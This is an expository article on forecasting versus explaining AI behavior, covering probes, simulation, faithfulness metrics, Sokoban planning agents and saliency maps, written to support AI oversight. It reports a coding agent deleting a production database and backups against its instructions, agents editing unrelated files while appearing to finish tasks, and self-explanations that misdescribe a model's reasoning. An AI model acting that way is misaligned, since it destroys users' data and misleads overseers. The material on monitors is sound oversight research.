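# Forecasting what an AI model will do versus explaining how it computes

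## The two strategies and how to judge them

Engineers write the procedure that trains a neural network, but nobody writes the rules the trained network uses to turn an input into an output. Training leaves those rules spread over billions of numbers, so anyone responsible for the network, such as a developer about to release it or a company about to give it access to its servers, needs a way to anticipate what it will do other than reading its rules. Researchers have tried two strategies. Forecasting means making a checkable statement, beforehand, of what a model will do or how often it will do it. Explaining means describing what in the input, or inside the model, produced an output.

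A coding agent, which is a language model that can run commands on a computer as well as write text, illustrates the difference. In April 2026, the agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental-management platform, and all its backups. The deletion took nine seconds and caused a 30-hour outage, according to the OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026). Chandler's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* (2026) reported that the agent had instructions not to run destructive commands unless someone explicitly asked for them. Smaller oversteps are common. The benchmark *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) found that coding agents modified unrelated files in up to 21.5% of file-management cases, and that agents that overstepped often still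 appeared to finish the task.

Suppose an overseer could freeze an AI agent a few commands before it deletes something. A forecaster would give the overseer a probability, perhaps a 30% chance that the agent deletes something outside its working folder within the next ten commands. The overseer can pause the agent based on that forecast, and can check whether about 30% of many such forecasts come true, but can't tell from the forecast what to fix. An explainer might instead say that the agent is treating the live database as a disposable test copy because a configuration file gives the two similar names. If that explanation is true, the overseer knows what to correct. However, the overseer still doesn't know how likely the deletion is, and a neat explanation like this one can be false.

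### What goes in and what comes out

Methods differ both in the evidence they use and in what they produce. Some forecasting methods use observations of a model's behavior and others use evidence from its internals, and the same is true of explanatory methods.

| | Produces a forecast | Produces an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| **Black-box: uses only inputs and outputs** | Run the agent many times on the task and count the deletions | Ask the agent why it chose the command |
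| **White-box: uses weights or activations** | Train a classifier on the network's internal numbers to predict a deletion | Trace the internal components that produced the command |

Sampling is the simplest way to make a black-box forecast. Levy, Goldberg and Stickland (2026), in *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task*, applied it to reasoning models, which write out a long chain of working before they answer. They ran a model ten times on each prompt to estimate how likely it was to repeat its answer. Each rerun takes as much compute as the original run, so this is impractical for every query in deployment. Levy and colleagues therefore used the reruns only to label training data, then trained a second model to predict the repeat rate from a single transcript. With the small model Qwen3.5-2B as the target, the forecaster's predictions had a rank correlation of 0.740 with the measured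 rates, where 1 is a perfect ordering and 0 is chance. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, reading the same transcripts as ordinary text, scored 0.224 and 0.267. The trained forecaster is hard to classify in the table because it reads only text but began as a copy of the target's weights. In tests on another target, OLMo-3-7B-Think, it did worse when it started from random weights.

A white-box forecast starts from activations, the numbers that each layer of a network computes while processing an input. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property or predict an outcome. In *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior*, Ashok and May (2025) trained probes on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B at the last token (word or word fragment) of the prompt, before the model had written anything, to predict the answer it would give after writing out its reasoning. They used a probe's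 prediction only when its confidence was high and otherwise ran the model as usual. Over 27 text-classification datasets, this cut the computation needed to run the model by 65% on average, and accuracy never fell by more than 1.4%. Similar probes predicted whether the model would refuse a request. On a set of malicious and benign prompts, they made high-confidence predictions in 83% of cases, and over 90% of those predictions were correct.

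The easiest source of a black-box explanation is the model itself. A self-explanation is text in which a model gives reasons for its answer, before or after giving it. Because a self-explanation is part of the model's output, people can read it without access to the network's internals, but it may not describe what the network did. Levy and colleagues gather a good deal of evidence for this. Hints that experimenters plant in a prompt can change the answer without appearing in the written reasoning, and edits to the reasoning often leave the answer unchanged.

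White-box explanations come mostly from mechanistic interpretability, the field that studies how a network's internal parts produce its behavior. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) surveys its methods. The central object is the circuit, a set of connected components that carry out one computation. Single neurons make poor components because one neuron often responds to several unrelated concepts. Researchers therefore often pass activations through a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network trained to reconstruct them using only a few active features from a very large dictionary. People or another language model then label each feature based on the text that activates it most. Anthropic has used white-box analysis to examine the internal representations that mediate a model's destructive actions, the kind of action at issue here.

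Gradients give a rougher explanation. A gradient measures how much an output changes when one number feeding into it changes slightly. Computing gradients back to the input produces a saliency map, which scores each pixel or word by how strongly the output depends on it. Barez and colleagues classify saliency maps separately from mechanistic methods because a map can show which words mattered without showing what the model did with them.

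The distinction between evidence and product matters because a predictor can read a model's internals and explain nothing. Ashok and May's probes, for example, output a label and a confidence but no reason. A probe's success also does not show that the model uses the information the probe found. *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025) warns that a powerful probe can learn a mapping that the model does not itself implement, and so score well "without evidencing a mechanism in the model". This matters little for forecasting if the predictions hold up on new data, but such a probe would be worthless as an explanation. Researchers still dispute whether some forecasts need white-box access at all.

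### The formal target

Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, state precisely what a forecaster of an agent is trying to estimate. At step *t* the environment is in state $S_t$, the agent takes action $A_t$ and receives reward $R_t$. Write $H_t$ for these three together and $H_{t:T}$ for the trajectory from now until the last step $T$. The target is the distribution of some function $f$ of that future trajectory, given the present state and action:

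$$P\big(f(H_{t:T}) \mid S_t, A_t\big)$$

The choice of $f$ settles what the forecast is about. If the overseer wants to know which actions come next, $f$ lists the next $L$ of them:

$$P\big(A_{t+1}, A_{t+2}, \ldots, A_{t+L} \mid S_t, A_t\big)$$

If the overseer only wants to know whether some event will occur within $L$ steps, a function $g$ marks the event, taking the value 1 when it happens and 0 otherwise:

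$$P\Big(\bigcup_{k=1}^{L} \{g(S_{t+k}, A_{t+k}) = 1\} \;\Big|\; S_t, A_t\Big)$$

The union sign means "in at least one of these steps". For the coding agent, $g$ could equal 1 for any command that deletes a file outside the working folder. Many different command sequences end in the same deletion, and an event forecaster doesn't have to predict which one the agent will run.

Even someone who knows the agent's complete decision rule can't calculate these probabilities directly, because the future states are unknown. For example, the agent's action three steps from now depends on what the server returns two steps from now. Chung and colleagues instead trained predictors on recorded behavior, gave some of them access to the agent's inner computations, and tested them on a box-pushing puzzle. When hidden activations improved a prediction, the researchers did not explain why, calling interpretability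 "outside the scope of this paper".

### Scoring a forecast

Accuracy, the share of forecasts that turn out right, is a poor score for rare events. Suppose 10 of 1,000 runs of a coding agent end in an unwanted deletion, and a monitor flags 20 runs, including 8 of those 10. Its accuracy is 98.6%, which is lower than the 99% a monitor would get by never flagging anything.

Precision and recall show the difference. Precision is the share of flagged runs that were bad, here 8 of 20, or 40%. Recall is the share of bad runs that the monitor flagged, here 8 of 10, or 80%. The never-flagging monitor has a recall of zero. Some researchers combine the two measures into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which is low whenever either is low.

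Both depend on where the overseer sets the alarm threshold, but AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen bad run gets a higher risk score than a randomly chosen good one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation. A forecaster is calibrated if its predicted risks match how often runs go wrong, so about 30% of the runs it gives a 30% risk should go wrong. In this example, a forecaster that gives every run a 1% risk would be perfectly calibrated but have an AUROC of 0.5, so a company could use it to estimate the number of accidents but not to choose which runs to stop.

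### Faithfulness and counterfactual simulatability

Explanations should be judged by their faithfulness, the degree to which they match what drives the model's behavior. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) urged researchers to stop treating faithfulness as binary, because hardly any explanation of a large network would pass an all-or-nothing test. Faithfulness differs from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation seems to a person.

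*Do Models Explain Themselves?* (Chen, Zhong and colleagues, 2023) gives an example of the gap. When asked whether it is hard to get a BLT in Casablanca, GPT-4 answered yes and explained that Morocco is a Muslim-majority country where people seldom eat pork. A reader would infer from this sensible explanation that GPT-4 would also say pork belly is hard to find there, but when asked, it said pork belly was not hard to find.

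Chen and colleagues turned this into a test called counterfactual simulatability, which measures whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's output on an altered input. If a model says that eagles can fly because "all birds can fly", a reader should expect it to say that penguins can fly too. In the test, a language model writes altered questions that bear on the explanation. Human annotators infer from the explanation how the original model would answer each one, and set aside any question whose answer they can't infer from it. The researchers then put the remaining questions to the original model. Simulation precision, which is different from the monitor precision described above, is the share of these questions on which the model's answer matches the annotators' inference. Generality is one minus the average similarity between the questions, so an explanation that covers more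 varied cases scores higher.

On yes-or-no questions, explanations from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had a precision of about 80%, which Chen and colleagues consider low. Precision did not correlate with plausibility, so training a model to write explanations that people like may not make them more informative.

A score of 80% is hard to interpret without knowing how well people would have guessed with no explanation. Later studies, among them *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026), therefore compare predictions made with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the gain as a fraction of the possible improvement:

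$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{Acc}_{\text{with}} - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}{1 - \text{Acc}_{\text{without}}}$$

Normalized simulatability gain (NSG) measures the share of a predictor's error that explanations remove. If a predictor is right 70% of the time without explanations and 79% with them, the explanations have removed 9 of 30 points of error, an NSG of 30%. The 9-point gain is often called uplift, the improvement from adding a tool to the same predictor. Mayne and colleagues tested 18 models on 7,000 pairs of questions, drawn mostly from real records such as those of heart-disease patients, and used other language models as the predictors. The NSG ranged from 11% to 36.5%. Between 5% and 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that every predictor that read them got the answer wrong. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car run into four men and explained that it would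 not take active measures, but when the sexes were swapped, it swerved into the men.

An explanation can help people predict a model's behavior without describing how the model computes it. Mayne and colleagues treat predictive help as a test of faithfulness, and they found that models' explanations of themselves helped more than explanations of the same answers by other models, even stronger ones. This is decent evidence that self-explanations contain some information about the model that other models lack. It doesn't show that they describe the model's mechanism, because two models can behave identically on a set of inputs and compute their answers quite differently. An explanation can also be faithful without helping anyone predict behavior. Chen and colleagues point out that a model's raw weights are a perfectly faithful account of it, but hardly anyone could predict anything by reading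 them.

Circuit researchers therefore test faithfulness by intervention. They disable a circuit to see whether the behavior degrades (necessity), or disrupt everything outside it to see whether the behavior persists (sufficiency). Barez and colleagues estimate that a circuit typically accounts for 60–80% of the variation in the behavior it is supposed to explain.

### Why the best predictor may explain badly

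Statisticians met this problem long before language models. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, argues that researchers in many fields wrongly assume that a model with high explanatory power must also predict well. The expected squared error of a prediction has three parts:

$$\text{expected error} = \text{noise} + \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance}$$

Prediction error has three parts. Noise is randomness that no model can remove, bias is error from having the wrong form of model, and variance is error from estimating the model on a limited sample. Someone seeking an explanation wants the bias as low as possible, since bias means the theory is wrong. Someone seeking predictions wants only a low total, and may accept a false model that is easier to estimate. Shmueli shows that when an outcome depends on two variables, leaving one out of the model can improve predictions if the data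 are noisy, the sample is small, the variables are highly correlated or the omitted one has a weak effect. A historical example of a false model used for prediction is Ptolemaic astronomy, which navigators went on using long after astronomers had shown it to be wrong.

The argument applies fairly well to AI oversight. An overseer usually has few recorded failures to learn from, and with so little data a crude model can predict better than a truer account of the mechanism. Shmueli advised treating explanatory power and predictive accuracy as two dimensions and reporting both.

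### Four criteria

The first test of an explanation is whether it is faithful to the model's computation. A pure forecast makes no claim about causes, so it has to be judged by its record of accuracy and calibration.

The strategies can also be judged by how much money, computing and skilled labor they require, and when they require it. To train their forecaster, Levy and colleagues needed ten runs for every training prompt and, for a second task, ten more for every altered version of the prompt. Once trained, the forecaster used less than a ten-thousandth of the computing of the large models it outperformed. Mechanistic work takes a lot of researchers' time, and most circuit methods explain how a model produces a single token, whereas an agent's task can involve many thousands.

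Methods that otherwise do well most often fall short on robustness to distribution shift, a difference between the inputs used to build or test a method and those it is later applied to. Ashok and May's probes come with a mathematical guarantee on their error rate, but it holds only if new inputs resemble the ones used for calibration. On unseen datasets, the probes' accuracy fell by a modest 2.3% on average. Levy and colleagues' forecaster did worse. When it was trained on two datasets and tested on a third, a set of logic puzzles, its rank correlation for repeated answers was 0.005, no better than chance. Further training on examples from the new dataset raised it to 0.438.

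The last criterion is advance warning, which means flagging dangerous behavior while someone can still prevent it. The PocketOS agent gave an account of its conduct, but only after the deletion, according to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*. A probe that reads the prompt can flag a problem before the model writes anything, although Ashok and May found such probes less accurate when the output that followed was long. This is a limitation for monitoring agents, which may issue a damaging command hours into a task.

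## Predicting a puzzle-solving agent's next five moves

Chung and colleagues ran an early comparison of forecasts made from an agent's internals with forecasts made by simulating its behavior. They used Sokoban, a puzzle game in which the player walks around a small walled grid and pushes four boxes onto four targets. The player can't pull boxes, so pushing one into a corner can make a level unsolvable, and good play takes planning. A level can also be solved in several ways, so a forecaster can't work out one solution and assume the agent will follow it.

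### The four agents

All four agents learned the game by reinforcement learning, which is trial and error guided by rewards. They differ in how they plan, if they plan at all.

MuZero and Thinker plan explicitly. Each has a world model, a network that predicts how an action will change the environment, and uses it to try out imagined sequences of moves, called rollouts, before making a real move. MuZero chooses its rollouts with a hand-written search algorithm, Monte Carlo tree search, while Thinker learns how to search during training.

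DRC (Deep Repeated ConvLSTM) is a recurrent network, so it carries a memory from one step to the next, and it runs its layers several times before each move. It has no world model or search algorithm, but it behaves like a planner. For example, it solves more levels when it gets extra computing time before its first move. Chung and colleagues therefore call it an implicit planner. IMPALA, the last of the four, is a fairly ordinary image-processing network, which they class as non-planning.

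They define an agent's inner state as all the intermediate computation behind its next action. The predictor received only a selected part of it:

| Agent | Planning | Inner state given to the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| MuZero | Explicit, with a hand-written search | The rollout that the search visited most |
| Thinker | Explicit, with a learned search | All of its rollouts |
| DRC | Implicit | The memory after each run through the layers |
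| IMPALA | None | The output of the last convolutional block |

### Reading the inner state or simulating the agent

Each agent trained on 25 million transitions, or single steps of play. The researchers then recorded up to 50,000 transitions from the finished agent to train a predictor, and another 10,000 to test it. The predictor received the board, the agent's current move and its inner state, and learned to predict the next five moves. A baseline predictor received only the board and the current move, so the difference in performance between the two shows how much the inner state improves prediction.

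The simulation method gives the predictor the real board and, instead of the agent's inner state, a rollout of the agent playing five moves in a simulated game. To produce the rollout, the researchers trained a world model of Sokoban alongside each agent and started it from the current board. One rollout was enough because the agent always took its top-ranked move and the world model had no randomness. Simulation is a black-box method because it uses only the agent's responses to boards, but the overseer must be able to run the agent at will. In their conference slides, Chung and colleagues compare the inner-state method to reading an animal's neurons and simulation to putting the animal in a "matrix-like environment" to see what it does.

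An action forecast counted as correct only if all five moves were right, so a predictor with a 90% chance of getting each move right would score 59% if its errors were independent. The researchers also tested event forecasts. They painted a random empty square blue, which had no effect on the game, and asked whether the agent would stand on it within five steps. They scored these forecasts by F1 because the agent usually has no reason to go to that square.

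### Results with an accurate world model

With 50,000 training transitions, giving the predictor MuZero's plan raised its accuracy on the agent's next five moves from 40% to 87%. If errors were independent, accuracy on each move would have risen from about 83% to 97%. Thinker's plans gave a similar gain. The hidden states of DRC and IMPALA moderately improved action forecasts, although the gain for IMPALA was minimal according to the slides.

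Hidden states did not improve forecasts about the blue square. Chung and colleagues think the agents probably ignore the square because it doesn't affect reward. In a follow-up test, giving the predictor the output of all of IMPALA's blocks improved event forecasts slightly, probably because the earlier blocks still encode the square's location. Access to MuZero's and Thinker's plans improved event forecasts a lot, but this depended on the researchers having trained the world models to reproduce the whole board, including features that don't affect reward. A monitor that reads a coding agent's internals could likewise fail to predict damage to files if the agent's training gave it no reason to keep track of them.

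Forecasts of actions and events from simulated rollouts of DRC and IMPALA were even more accurate than forecasts from the plans of MuZero and Thinker. This isn't very surprising, because the world model was an almost perfect copy of the game, and an agent that always takes its top-ranked move will do nearly the same thing in both.

### Results with a poor world model

Few real environments are as easy to copy as Sokoban. Chung and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment in three settings where the world model was bound to make mistakes:

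- **A small model.** They cut the number of channels in part of the world model from 128 to 32. In one example it predicted that the agent would push a box through a wall, and the blue square vanished.
- **Random failures.** The game ignored the agent's chosen move 25% of the time. The world model could output only one future, so its picture of the agent gradually faded.
- **A misleading display.** The game showed the player's character up to one step away from its true position, and the character disappeared from the world model's predictions entirely.

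Action forecasts generally lost less accuracy when they came from the plans of MuZero and Thinker than from simulations of DRC and IMPALA. Chung and colleagues give two reasons. A planner can plan well with a world model that predicts images poorly, as long as the model predicts rewards and the value of positions well. MuZero and Thinker had also trained with their flawed world models, so they could adapt to the flaws. DRC and IMPALA had never encountered a board with a half-faded player. The forecasting method itself therefore caused a distribution shift, and an agent facing unfamiliar inputs may act quite differently from how it acts in the real game.

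Event forecasts were more accurate with plans in some settings and with simulation in others, probably because a bad world model often gets the event wrong. If the blue square is missing from the predicted board, even a correct list of moves won't show whether the agent steps on it.

### Problems with the comparison

The robustness result compares different methods on different agents. The researchers applied both methods to DRC and IMPALA only with the accurate world model, where simulation clearly predicted better. In the three degraded settings, they compared plans from MuZero and Thinker with simulations of DRC and IMPALA, so the difference could come partly from the agents. They also trained only one agent of each type for these settings, rather than the three they trained for the main experiment.

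The paper leaves out simulations of MuZero and Thinker for a practical reason. These agents plan before every move, so an agent at the fifth simulated step would need to look another five steps ahead, and the world model would have to stay accurate for ten steps instead of five. It is harder to see why the paper leaves out forecasts from DRC's hidden states. DRC doesn't use a world model, so shrinking the world model changes neither the agent nor the game, and these forecasts would have lost no accuracy. Including them would have given cleaner evidence that forecasting from an agent's internals is robust, although they started from a lower accuracy.

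The main result for MuZero is also a very easy case of reading internals. MuZero's most-visited rollout is a list of future moves that it tends by design to follow. The list is in almost the same form as the answer the predictor has to give, so nobody has to decode anything. The rollout is itself a simulation in a world model, run by the agent instead of the overseer. The jump from 40% to 87% therefore shows that an agent's written-out plan is very useful for prediction when the agent has one and acts on it, but it gives little evidence about whether an overseer could recover a plan from a network's activations.

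Sokoban was also an easy case for simulation, because the game is small and follows fixed rules, and the researchers had millions of transitions to learn them from. A company's live servers would be much harder to model, which is a problem for guardrails that use world models to check a language-model agent's actions. Even a good forecaster raises false alarms, and Chung and colleagues warn that these could lead an overseer to shut down an agent that was not going to do anything wrong.

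### What DRC's memory contains

Chung and colleagues suggested two explanations for the moderate uplift from hidden states. The network might store a plan in them, or just a description of the board that is easier to learn from than the raw image. Chung and Krueger then took up the question with new collaborators in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025). They trained a DRC agent on 250 million transitions and looked for a plan in its memory.

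They began by guessing what a plan would look like. DRC's memory has the same grid layout as the board, with 32 numbers per layer for every square, so a plan could consist of a label on each square. One label would give the direction from which the agent will next enter the square, and another the direction in which it will next push a box off it. Either could also be "never". The researchers trained linear probes to recover these labels from the numbers at a single square. If $g_{x,y}$ stands for those numbers, a probe gives each possible label $k$ the score

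$$l_k = w_k^\top g_{x,y}$$

and picks the label with the highest score. Each probe had only 160 parameters, so it was unlikely to be solving the puzzle itself. The probes did far better than similar ones trained on the raw board.

When the researchers drew the decoded labels as arrows, the arrows mostly formed routes from boxes to targets. The routes seemed to grow forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time, and the agent sometimes dropped a blocked route for a longer one. The decoded plans also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before moving.

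To test whether the agent uses these labels, Bush and colleagues changed them. They built levels with a short route and a long route, and added the probe's own weights to the memory at chosen squares:

$$g'_{x,y} = g_{x,y} + w_k$$

They wrote "never" along the short route and a direction at the start of the long one. When they edited the third layer, the agent solved the level by the long route in 98.8% of attempts when the choice was where to walk, and in 80.6% when it was where to push a box. Edits of similar size with random weights succeeded 27.8% and 4.1% of the time. This is good evidence that DRC's memory holds a plan that drives its behavior, which favors the first of Chung and colleagues' explanations. IMPALA's case is less clear. Bush and colleagues also found evidence of planning in a ResNet, the same general type of network as IMPALA's, so "non-planning" may be the wrong label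 for IMPALA.

### Where forecasting and explaining come apart

In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (2024), Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues studied another DRC agent at the same time, using hard levels from a standard collection instead of hand-made ones. Their probe for box directions had an F1 of 86.4% and predicted at least 90% of box moves 50 steps before they happened. Their probe for the agent's own direction had an F1 of 72.3%.

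The two probes differed much more when the researchers intervened. For a probe with weights $p$, they changed the activations $h$ just enough to raise the probe's score to a chosen level $\alpha$:

$$h' = h + \frac{p}{\|p\|^2}\,\max(0,\ \alpha - p\cdot h)$$

Editing the box-direction labels changed the agent's behavior as intended in 49.3% of cases. The rate was 82.5% under a more lenient test, which counted a success if the box could be redirected in any of three alternative directions without an obvious deadlock. For the agent-direction probe, the rates were 7.1% and 20.7%. An overseer could use the agent-direction probe to forecast the agent's behavior, but would be wrong to cite it as the cause.

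The decoded plan also explained why DRC sometimes walks in a circle early in a level without touching a box, which looks like a mistake because every step reduces its reward. Taufeeque and colleagues found that the plan improved faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and that about 75% of the early circles disappeared when they gave the agent six steps of thinking time first. The agent was apparently circling to gain time to compute. A forecaster trained on enough recordings could learn that circles are common early on, but this explanation also lets us predict that extra thinking time will prevent many of them.

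In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later inspected all 96 channels of DRC's hidden state by hand instead of using probes. A channel holds one number per square, so it can be drawn as a map of the board. They found that 59 of the channels hold the plan directly. For example, a "box right" channel is strongly active on the squares from which a box will later move right. Erasing the stored contents of these path channels cut the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 channels. To compare equal numbers of channels, they also erased a random 37 path channels, and the drop was still 41.3%.

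Editing path channels steered the agent better than editing along the earlier probes' directions. Under the lenient test, success rose from 82.5% to 86.3% for box movements and from 20.7% to 53.2% for agent movements. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that "probes find a predictive, not causal representation". The probes had put weight on both the path channels and channels that only correlate with them.

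Because the plan sits in individual channels, the researchers could read much of the planning procedure from the network's weights:

1. The network marks the first few squares of possible routes next to boxes and targets.
2. Small grids of weights, which the researchers call plan extension kernels, copy each mark to the next square along. Some work forward from boxes and others work backward from targets.
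3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative values. The same kernels carry these back along a blocked route and erase it.
4. Where two routes compete for a square, the stronger one suppresses the other.

The network tends to choose short routes because they connect a box to a target sooner, not because the values in the path channels reflect route length. The researchers used this to make the agent take the longer of two routes. They also multiplied the plan extension kernels by 1.4, and an agent that had trained only on 10×10 boards then solved a 40×40 level. A wrong explanation would probably fail these tests. The main parts of the mechanism also appeared in four other networks trained from different random starts. The account is still partial. The researchers couldn't label 21 of the channels, and whether the procedure amounts to search is open to argument. The 2024 study found no sign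 that the network scores several complete plans and picks the best.

If DRC's memory contains such a readable plan, it is a little odd that the memory helped Chung and colleagues' predictor only moderately. Their agent had trained for a tenth as long as Bush and colleagues', so its plans may have been less developed. Their test was also harder in one respect, since it required predicting five consecutive moves in order, while the probes only had to predict what would happen at a given square whenever the agent or a box got there. The memory may also have helped less because their predictor had to learn how the plan was laid out from 50,000 examples, whereas the probes had the layout built in. If so, explaining DRC's memory first would have made forecasting easier, but this is a guess because none of the interpretability studies ran the five-move test.

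The explanation took much more skilled work than the forecasts. Chung and colleagues trained all the predictors for a single agent in about two days on one graphics processor, while explaining DRC took several studies, even though the network has only 1.29 million parameters. AI may reduce this work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?* (2026), Du and Chung gave a trained Sokoban agent to a team of six AI research agents with no internet access. On average, the team rediscovered 8.33 of the 11 findings that Du and Chung had listed from Bush and colleagues' paper. The underlying models may have seen that paper in training, but other research systems built on the same models recovered at most 19% of the findings, so memory alone probably doesn't explain the result. The team was good at finding information with probes but weaker at showing how the network used it, and it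 missed that the agent plans from both ends.

### Plans inside a language-model agent

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked the same question about a language model. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, navigate text mazes to a goal square, one move at a time. They then trained a small decoder to predict the agent's upcoming moves from its activations. Like Chung and colleagues, they counted a sequence as correct only if every move was right. The decoder had to output all the moves at once, which made it harder to produce a plausible route by building on its own earlier guesses.

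The best decoder predicted the next move correctly 66% of the time, using activations from just after the model had written out its reasoning. The best result for predicting all of the next five moves was 7.3%. Random guessing would get five moves right about 0.1% of the time, so the activations contain some information about the plan, but far too little to rely on. Activations from before the reasoning were worse for predicting the next move (41.5%) but better for sequences of five moves or more. Arghal and colleagues suggest that reasoning shifts the model's internal focus from the whole maze to the next step. If so, the moment before an action would be a poor time for an overseer to look for early warning of long-term plans.

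Random guessing is a weak baseline for this task. The agent's moves were optimal 97.3% of the time on the smallest mazes and 78.7% on the largest, so an ordinary pathfinding program with no access to the model might well forecast five moves better than the decoder did. The model's activations were more useful for explaining errors. Arghal and colleagues also decoded a rough map of the maze from them, and on average 57.9% of the agent's suboptimal moves would have been optimal if that map had been correct. This suggests the agent was often heading for the right goal but misrepresented the maze, which would be hard to tell from its moves alone.

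There is much less causal evidence for language models than for DRC. Arghal and colleagues replaced an agent's activations with ones from a maze where the agent or the goal was somewhere else. Replacing them in a single layer had no effect on the agent's choices, which changed only when all layers were replaced at once. Probes for longer-range planning in ordinary text have also been hard to interpret, and *Internal Planning in Language Models* calls its results from predicting future hidden states "inconclusive". DRC was unusually easy to study because its memory is laid out like the board, so the researchers knew where on the grid to look for each part of the plan, whereas a language model's activations have no such layout.

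## Saliency maps of game-playing agents

A saliency map scores parts of a network's input, which people can already read, so it avoids the problem of decoding the network's internal layout. For an agent playing an Atari game, the map is a heatmap drawn over the screen. Researchers first used these maps to explain agents' strategies and only later checked whether the explanations were true.

### Three ways to compute a map

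For an input $x$ made up of pixel values $x_i$ and an output $f(x)$, such as the score for moving left, a plain gradient map gives each pixel the slope

$$\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

Gradients are cheap to compute, but the maps they gave for game agents were hard to read. Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2017), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, thought this was because a gradient can point toward changes with no physical meaning, which no real game screen would show. They instead blurred one small patch of the screen at a time. Let $I$ be the current frame, $A(I)$ a blurred copy of it, and $M(i,j)$ a mask that is strongest at pixel $(i,j)$ and fades out around it. The altered frame is

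$$I' = I \odot (1 - M(i,j)) + A(I) \odot M(i,j)$$

where $\odot$ means multiplying pixel by pixel. The saliency of the location is the size of the resulting change in the agent's action scores $\pi$:

$$S(i,j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\lVert \pi(I) - \pi(I') \rVert^2$$

Blurring the ball in Pong makes its position uncertain without adding a new object to the screen, as a gray square would. Greydanus and colleagues scored every fifth pixel in each direction, so mapping an 80×80 frame required 256 altered frames.

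Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, addressed a different weakness of gradients. Take $f(x) = \min(x, 1)$, which rises until $x = 1$ and is flat afterwards. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so a gradient map gives $x$ no importance, yet lowering $x$ to 0 changes the output from 1 to 0. Their method, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$, such as a black image, to the real input:

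$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + \alpha(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

With a baseline of 0, the slope in the example is 1 along the first half of the line and 0 along the second. The integral is ½ and the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which equals the change in the output. The feature scores always add up to the difference between the model's output at the input and at the baseline, a property called completeness. In practice the method takes 20 to 300 gradient computations.

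The result depends on the baseline. In the same example, a baseline of 1.5 gives a score of 0, because $f$ equals 1 at both ends of the line. There is also more than one reasonable way to divide credit between features. For $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3), integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$. The Shapley method, which averages over the orders in which the features could change, splits the credit equally. Sundararajan and colleagues admit that preferring either answer seems "somewhat subjective".

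### Maps of networks that have learned nothing

If a saliency map explains what a network has learned, it should change when random weights replace the learned ones. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) tested this on image classifiers by replacing the weights layer by layer, from the output down, and comparing each new map with the original.

Randomizing the network's weights changed the maps from plain gradients and from GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer to score regions of the image. Guided Backprop, a variant that discards negative gradients during backpropagation, gave almost the same map even when every weight was random. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird stayed visible after the researchers had randomized several blocks of layers, but the pattern of positive and negative scores lost its correlation with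 the original almost immediately. The outline probably survived because integrated gradients multiplies each gradient by the input's distance from the baseline, so shapes in the image appear in the map regardless of what the network computes.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues trained networks on shuffled labels until they had memorized more than 95% of them. The shuffled labels carried no information about which digit an image showed, but Guided Backprop still marked most of the digit as relevant. An edge detector, which outlines shapes without using any network, produced maps that looked much like some of the saliency maps. A map that highlights the right object is therefore weak evidence about the network, since the object may be the only thing in the picture with edges.

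Passing the randomization test is also weak evidence that a method is faithful. The plain gradient passes, although it is misleading for $\min(x, 1)$. Whether a method fails depends partly on the task. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) ran the test on images that contained several objects, only one of which determined the label, and Guided Backprop passed. A failure can therefore rule out a method only for the task tested.

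### Checking claims about Atari agents

Greydanus and colleagues used their blur maps to study how strong agents played. Their Pong agent beat the game's built-in opponent more than 95% of the time, often with a shot the opponent couldn't return. From watching it play, they thought it was luring the opponent to the bottom of the screen, then aiming for the top. In the maps, the agent's choices as it lined up the shot appeared to depend on its own paddle and hardly at all on the ball. They concluded that it had learned a fixed series of moves that worked because both the ball and the opponent were predictable.

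If this is right, the agent should do badly against a different opponent, which would be useful to know before relying on it. However, the explanation came from looking at the maps. According to *A Differentiable Atari VCS* (Maier, Bayer and Krauss, 2026), Greydanus and colleagues verified their maps in only one case, where they had planted the answer themselves. They added pixels to the top of the screen encoding the move an expert agent would make, then trained some agents with these hints and others with random values in the same place. They couldn't tell the two groups apart by watching them play, but the maps clearly showed that the first group relied on the hints. This is good evidence that a saliency map can expose a shortcut that people can't see by watching the agent play, although a few pixels that give away the answer are about the easiest shortcut to find.

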